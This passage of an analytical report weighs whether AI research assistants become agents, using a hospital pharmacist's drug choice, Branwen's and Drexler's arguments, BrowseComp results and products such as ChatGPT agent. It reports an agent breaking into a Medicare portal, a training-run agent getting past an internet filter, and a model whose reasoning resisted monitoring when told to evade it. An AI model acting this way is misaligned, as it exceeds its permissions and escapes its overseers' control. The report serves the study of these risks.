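Those orders may do no harm if the drugs are equally good. But if the lean comes from a mistake, it reaches hundreds of hospitals at once, and a pharmacist who asks a colleague elsewhere for a second opinion may hear the same assistant's arguments again. She could rely less on one assistant's judgment by asking for the best case for B as well as the best case for A, preferably from systems built by different companies. A second run would take another twenty minutes and cost a few dollars. She would still have to weigh the two cases herself, and both systems could miss the same study.

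## Whether useful tools are turned into agents

People who call a research assistant a tool often say that it *remains* one, which is a claim about the future too. Critics reply that it won't last. A system that gives good advice would be more useful if it could also act on the advice, so somebody will sooner or later let it. This movement, from systems that only report to systems that also carry out what they recommend, is the drift toward agency. At least three different things could count as examples:

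- A system acts more widely during a run than anyone intended, as OpenAI's model did when it broke into the Medicare portal.
- A product gains permissions. The developer of the pharmacist's assistant might add a button that lets it place the order it has just recommended.
- Buyers replace the tool. The hospital might cancel its subscription and buy a system that manages the drug stock by itself.

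Customer demand doesn't explain a break-in during a search, because that is a failure developers try to prevent. Demand could well explain permissions and purchases, which are choices. A new permission changes the product the pharmacist already has, perhaps without her asking for it. But if other hospitals buy ordering systems, her assistant can stay the same and just have fewer customers.

### The hours a person adds

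Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known case for expecting useful tools to be turned into agents. It makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic argument is that people want results, and advice is only a substitute for them. A driver asks for directions because he wants to be at his destination, and he would rather get there without driving. Advice also leaves the remaining work to a person, who is slow.

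Take a job of ten hours, in which eight go on research and two on deciding and carrying out the decision. If research became instant, the two hours would remain, so the job could become at most five times faster. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If research takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

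1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and with p = 0.8 this never exceeds 5, however large s is.

If a research assistant does the eight hours of research in twenty minutes, the whole job takes two hours and twenty minutes and is done about 4.3 times as fast. Speeding up the research further can add little. Cutting it to ten minutes would raise the speedup only to 4.6, while halving the person's two hours would raise it to 7.5. The person's share of the time has grown from 20% to about 86%, and each improvement in the research increases the incentive to remove the person. Branwen thinks the gain in speed may eventually justify replacing the person with a system that is worse in many other respects.

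Branwen's examples include high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to firms that didn't, and "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and the human picked among its suggestions. By Branwen's account, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games from about 2007, so human involvement was making the team's play worse as well as slower. He says people now mostly prepare opening moves.

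The pharmacist, by contrast, can spend two hours on a decision that will stand for a year without anyone losing anything by the wait. Her time costs money, say $120 for the two hours. In the earlier example, pharmacists whose rejections were mostly correct cut the number of wrong orders from ten in a hundred to four. Doing without them would save $120 per decision but add six wrong orders per hundred, so it would save money overall only if a wrong order cost less than $2,000. A year of the wrong blood thinner would surely cost more than that, though a wrong box of gloves would cost less.

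The threshold rises as the reports improve. If only one report in a hundred were wrong and pharmacists still caught the same proportion of errors, doing without them would save money as long as a mistake cost less than $20,000. This is probably the most convincing form of the economic argument, because it assumes only that reports get better and that the people checking them are paid, not that decisions must be made as quickly as a trader's.

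Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he says "the pressure will always be there". That makes his claim hard to test, because even a hospital that kept its pharmacist for thirty years could have been under constant pressure to replace her.

### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen also argues that systems that choose their own actions learn and infer better. Suppose drug B is safer than drug A below some level of kidney function, on a scale from 1 to 100, and each study shows which drug is safer at one level. An assistant that reads studies at random needs roughly a hundred of them to locate the threshold to within a point. An assistant that can choose its studies starts in the middle of the scale, rules out half, repeats this with the remaining half, and finishes after seven studies.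 More generally, on simple problems of this kind, the number of examples a learner needs to reduce its error to ε is proportional to 1/ε if they arrive at random, but only to log(1/ε) if it can choose them.

He also cites AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. It first learned to predict the moves in human games. Its developers then had it play against itself, which took it from professional level to better than any human, partly because it could explore positions nobody had played.

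This is good evidence that choosing helps, but AlphaGo's moves against itself had no effect outside the computer. The same is true of much of Branwen's list, such as deciding which part of an input to focus on, how long to keep calculating, and which examples to train on. A system can do all of these and still leave every drug order to a person. So the argument mostly supports giving an assistant a search loop, which the pharmacist's assistant already has.

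It supports letting the assistant order drugs only if the orders would teach it something, which they could. A system that supplied a thousand hospitals might send drug A to half of them at random and drug B to the rest, and it would soon have better evidence about bleeding than the flawed records study. Reading can't fully replace such an experiment, and Scientist AI is designed not to run one itself. But the assistant could recommend the experiment and let people decide whether to run it, as they do with medical trials now. This would take longer, so the economic argument would still apply.

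### An agent that holds back

Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can send messages, as a tool does, and can also take other actions. Having more options can't make the best one worse, since the agent can do better than the tool when the extra actions help and otherwise behave exactly like it.

He calls the proof trivial and says it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it works long enough for the benefits of trying things out to outweigh the losses. He also notes that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the best tools and the best agents are equally intelligent, since it shows only that agents do "at least as well" as tools.

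The assumption about knowing when to stop is demanding. A real system chooses by estimating how good each option is, so extra options give it more chances to be wrong. Suppose the best report is worth 10 points to the hospital and the system estimates this correctly. Placing an order at once is worth 5, but half the time the system overestimates it at 12. A system that can only report always scores 10. One that can also order will do so half the time and average 7.5, even though the better option is still available to it.

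The proof also assumes that everything else is equal, which may not be true in a hospital. A hospital may be willing to load its confidential prices into a system that can't send email but not into one that can, so the tool would have information the agent lacks. Some buyers also want a guarantee. If a system has no access to the ordering software, the hospital can show an inspector that staff placed every order. It can't offer that guarantee with an agent that could have placed orders but chose not to.

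### What BrowseComp measures

If the argument about intelligence is right, a system that directs its own search should find things that other systems miss. The usual evidence is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. The answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. *BrowseComp* (Wei et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that GPT-4o, then the ordinary model in ChatGPT, answered 1.9% of the questions correctly with web browsing, while OpenAI's deep research answered 51.5% correctly.

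The best systems have since passed 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for the model of that name, released in September 2026. LLM Reference, a site that tracks published results, lists 92.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The highest figure in the notes to a similar ranking by Steel.dev is 93.3%, for several agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and working together. Each developer measured its own result.

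Adaptive search may not explain all of the jump from 1.9% to 51.5%. Both systems could use the web, and only deep research was built to pursue a question through many steps, but they were also different models. OpenAI had trained deep research specifically for browsing and long reasoning. Wei and colleagues also tested o1, an earlier reasoning model, which scored 9.9% without web access, about five times GPT-4o's score with web access.

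The later scores are harder to interpret because models can answer some questions from memory. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu removed the search tools and asked the questions again. One model, MiniMax M2.5, still scored 44.5%. When the researchers restored search but removed every document that supported the right answer, its score fell to 8.0%. More than half of the models' search queries were based on guesses they had generated about the answer rather than on anything they had found.

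The fall to 8.0% is less damning than it looks, because a careful researcher would also search for evidence on her own hypotheses and drop a hunch if she found no support for it. Still, the 44.5% shows that a high score can depend heavily on what a model learned in training. This affects comparisons over time most, because the answers have had more time to enter the training data of newer models.

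Other parts of the setup can also change the same model's score. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents and pairs the same models with different search engines. Better engines raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches. According to Steel.dev's notes, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% with one method of handling its earlier notes and 78.6% with another. The number of turns allowed also varies. A small model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reached 84.0%, but it could take up to 1,500 turns per question.

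Some tests come closer to isolating the effect of the loop. In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the small model GPT-4o-mini answered none of 60 BrowseComp questions correctly in one research system and six (10%) in an improved version. *BrowseMaster* (2025) got much better results from DeepSeek-R1, which scores close to zero by itself, by having one copy plan the search while another carried it out. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested the same models with limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. The best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns.

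These results favour the loop, but a system with 25 turns also reads more than one with a single turn. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same number of queries in two conditions. In one, it would write all the queries at the start. In the other, it would write each query after reading the previous result. The difference in performance would measure how much adapting the queries helps.

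That experiment would only test searching. BrowseComp's tasks don't involve buying, sending or changing anything, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an assistant with permission to order drugs understands them any better.

### Bounded services and tool mode

Drexler makes the fullest case against Branwen's prediction, arguing that advanced AI need not be a general agent. He pictures a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. The collection becomes general by including services that develop new services. It can produce agents, among other things, but no single system needs a goal that covers everything.

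Drexler accepts part of the economic argument. He expects competition to push people into handing over control of what he calls tactical decisions, where speed decides the outcome, as in guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less obvious standards of success. He sees little reason to give up control of these, because a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry could skim them and pick one by instinct.

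The choice between A and B is strategic by this test, because it sets the hospital's practice for a year and involves weighing bleeds against clots and cost. Reordering A when the shelf runs low is tactical. The hospital could reasonably keep a tool for choosing the drug and use an agent to reorder it.

The weak point is that people pick from a list by instinct. They keep their authority, but the experiment with the analysts showed how much an adviser's leanings can shape even slower choices. Drexler himself warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways, much as it has favoured food that stimulates the appetite.

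His argument also gives the tool position less support than it needs, because a bounded service may still act. A service that books operating theatres or pays invoices would be consistent with his argument, provided that its task stayed limited. If he is right, the drift from tools to agents need not end in a single machine that runs the hospital, but many products could still gain permissions along the way.

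Holden Karnofsky expected general AI to display its conclusions by default instead of acting on them, because developers can build it that way. The language models of 2023 gave his view some support, since they could discuss nearly any subject and ordinarily produced text for a person to read. But customers may want programs that also carry out their conclusions. Karnofsky himself planned to remove human checks as they proved unnecessary, so he was arguing more for a cautious start than for keeping AI a tool permanently.

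Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that software naturally takes the form of suggestions. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he pointed out that computers reallocate memory without their users' approval, and that cars adjust their fuel mixture and stability control without notifying the driver. Factory robots move parts themselves instead of flashing lights on a worker's bracelet to direct the work. People overlook these examples because they mainly notice the software they interact with. He thought that developers weigh the drawbacks of human advice against its benefits, and usually leave it out.

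He was right about most software, but in his examples engineers limited what the system could do before they took the human out. They could test a car's stability control on thousands of corners before selling the car, and it can only brake wheels and limit the engine. A system that can open any website and fill in any form has not been tested or restricted in this way. Its developers may still come to stop asking a person for approval because the system generally behaves well, and recent products show how far they have gone in that direction.

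### From deep research to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025. Ten days earlier it had released Operator, a separate system that used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. In July 2025 it combined the two in ChatGPT agent, which could research a question and act on the answer in the same session. The agent prompted the user for permission before consequential steps such as purchases.

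OpenAI's reasons for combining deep research with Operator, given in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), match both of Branwen's arguments fairly well. Deep research could not interact with websites to refine its results or reach pages behind a login, so being able to act improved its research. Operator was poor at long analysis, yet many users gave it jobs that suited deep research better, so they evidently had not separated tasks that needed a report from tasks that needed action. The combined system scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, against 51.5% for deep research, but OpenAI had changed the model as well as its permissions.

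By September 2026, it was ordinary for an AI system to both do research and take actions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can complete online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, as well as research a subject and draft the summary in the user's email. When instructions are incomplete, the version in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, asks a question and continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where it can, but waits for the user on consequential decisions.

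A person still makes the decision, but the system has to recognise when to ask for it. That is easy when placing the annual order for blood thinners. It is harder when changing a supplier's address in the hospital's records, which looks like clerical work but can cause a delivery to go astray. Software also now does some of the checking. OpenAI runs an automatic review that can refuse an agent's action without involving a person.

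Better behaviour makes such delegation easier to justify. In OpenAI's own test, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke misconduct, Astra produced bad outcomes in 2.4% of cases and its predecessor in 22.0%. With the automatic review on, the rates were 1.8% and 4.3%. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests with instructions to evade monitoring. People may therefore find its remaining failures harder to notice.

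Perplexity followed nearly the same timetable. It launched Deep Research in February 2025, and in July it released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that could send email, book meetings and buy things for the user. Two companies are too few to establish a general rule, and each was watching the other, but both took about five months to go from a tool that writes reports to one that takes actions.

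Neither company replaced its research product with the agent. OpenAI still offers deep research, with read-only access to connected apps, so a pharmacist who wants only a report can still get one. But the same subscription may now offer her a system that will also place the order, so she, or whoever manages the hospital's software, must decide whether to keep the assistant as a tool. OpenAI left Astra off by default for large organisations at launch, which at least requires someone to make that decision.

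### What people ask for and what they approve

If Branwen is right about what people want, they should increasingly ask for things to be done. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), the largest study of requests to ChatGPT, instead found that requests for information or advice had grown faster over the previous year. In its sample of consumer conversations, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the system to produce something, and 11% did neither.

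The study's "Doing" category, which covers requests to produce something, is broader than action in Karnofsky's sense. It made up 56% of work-related messages, but nearly three-quarters of the "Doing" messages were writing tasks, and a user who asks for a draft letter still has to send it. By Karnofsky's definitions, then, the AI was also acting as a tool in most of the "Doing" messages.

The data end in mid-2025, just as ChatGPT agent appeared, so they mostly record what people asked of a system that could do little except write. People rarely ask a program to buy something if it can't. Telling whether they preferred advice or had no alternative would require repeating the survey among people who have an agent available.

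Programmers have had that alternative for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with long experience did so in over 40%. Its longest uninterrupted stretches of work, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

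The experienced users also interrupted the system more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is often sensible for programmers, who can usually undo an edit to a file, but interrupting is little use after an email has been sent or an order has shipped. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers were irreversible, so most of the autonomy people have granted so far covers steps they could undo.

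Inside AI companies, people are delegating longer jobs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, which suggests they value the work. Yet the agents failed 75% of the complex programming tasks in one category, and OpenAI still calls humans central to the work. Its staff also know the tasks well enough to see when an agent has gone wrong, so their willingness to delegate is a poor guide to how much autonomy a hospital would grant.

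### The pause of September 2026

There has also been some movement away from agents. On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference here means running a trained model.

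Read literally, "tool-use" includes using a search engine, so the pause ruled out searching as well as placing orders. Without a search engine, a model has no search loop and can work only from what it learned in training and what someone gives it to read. Such a model is closer to the program Karnofsky sketched in 2011 than the pharmacist's assistant has ever been.

The pause shows that a company can take permissions away from its systems even when they are valuable, and that the fear of disaster Branwen mentioned can outweigh the economic pressure for a time. But OpenAI did not switch to building tools. It said it would resume training when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and news agencies described the measure chiefly as a halt to training its latest models. The pause also came only after an agent had escaped, which is not the cautious order Karnofsky had in mind.

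A competitor that didn't pause could have gained ground in the meantime, and Branwen expects agents to win in that situation. A hospital faces much less of this competitive pressure. No rival will take its patients because its pharmacist spent two hours on a decision, and it can choose a product that isn't connected to its ordering software. Its difficulty is more likely to come from the developer, which could add a permission in an update. The hospital needs to know about such a change and be able to refuse it.
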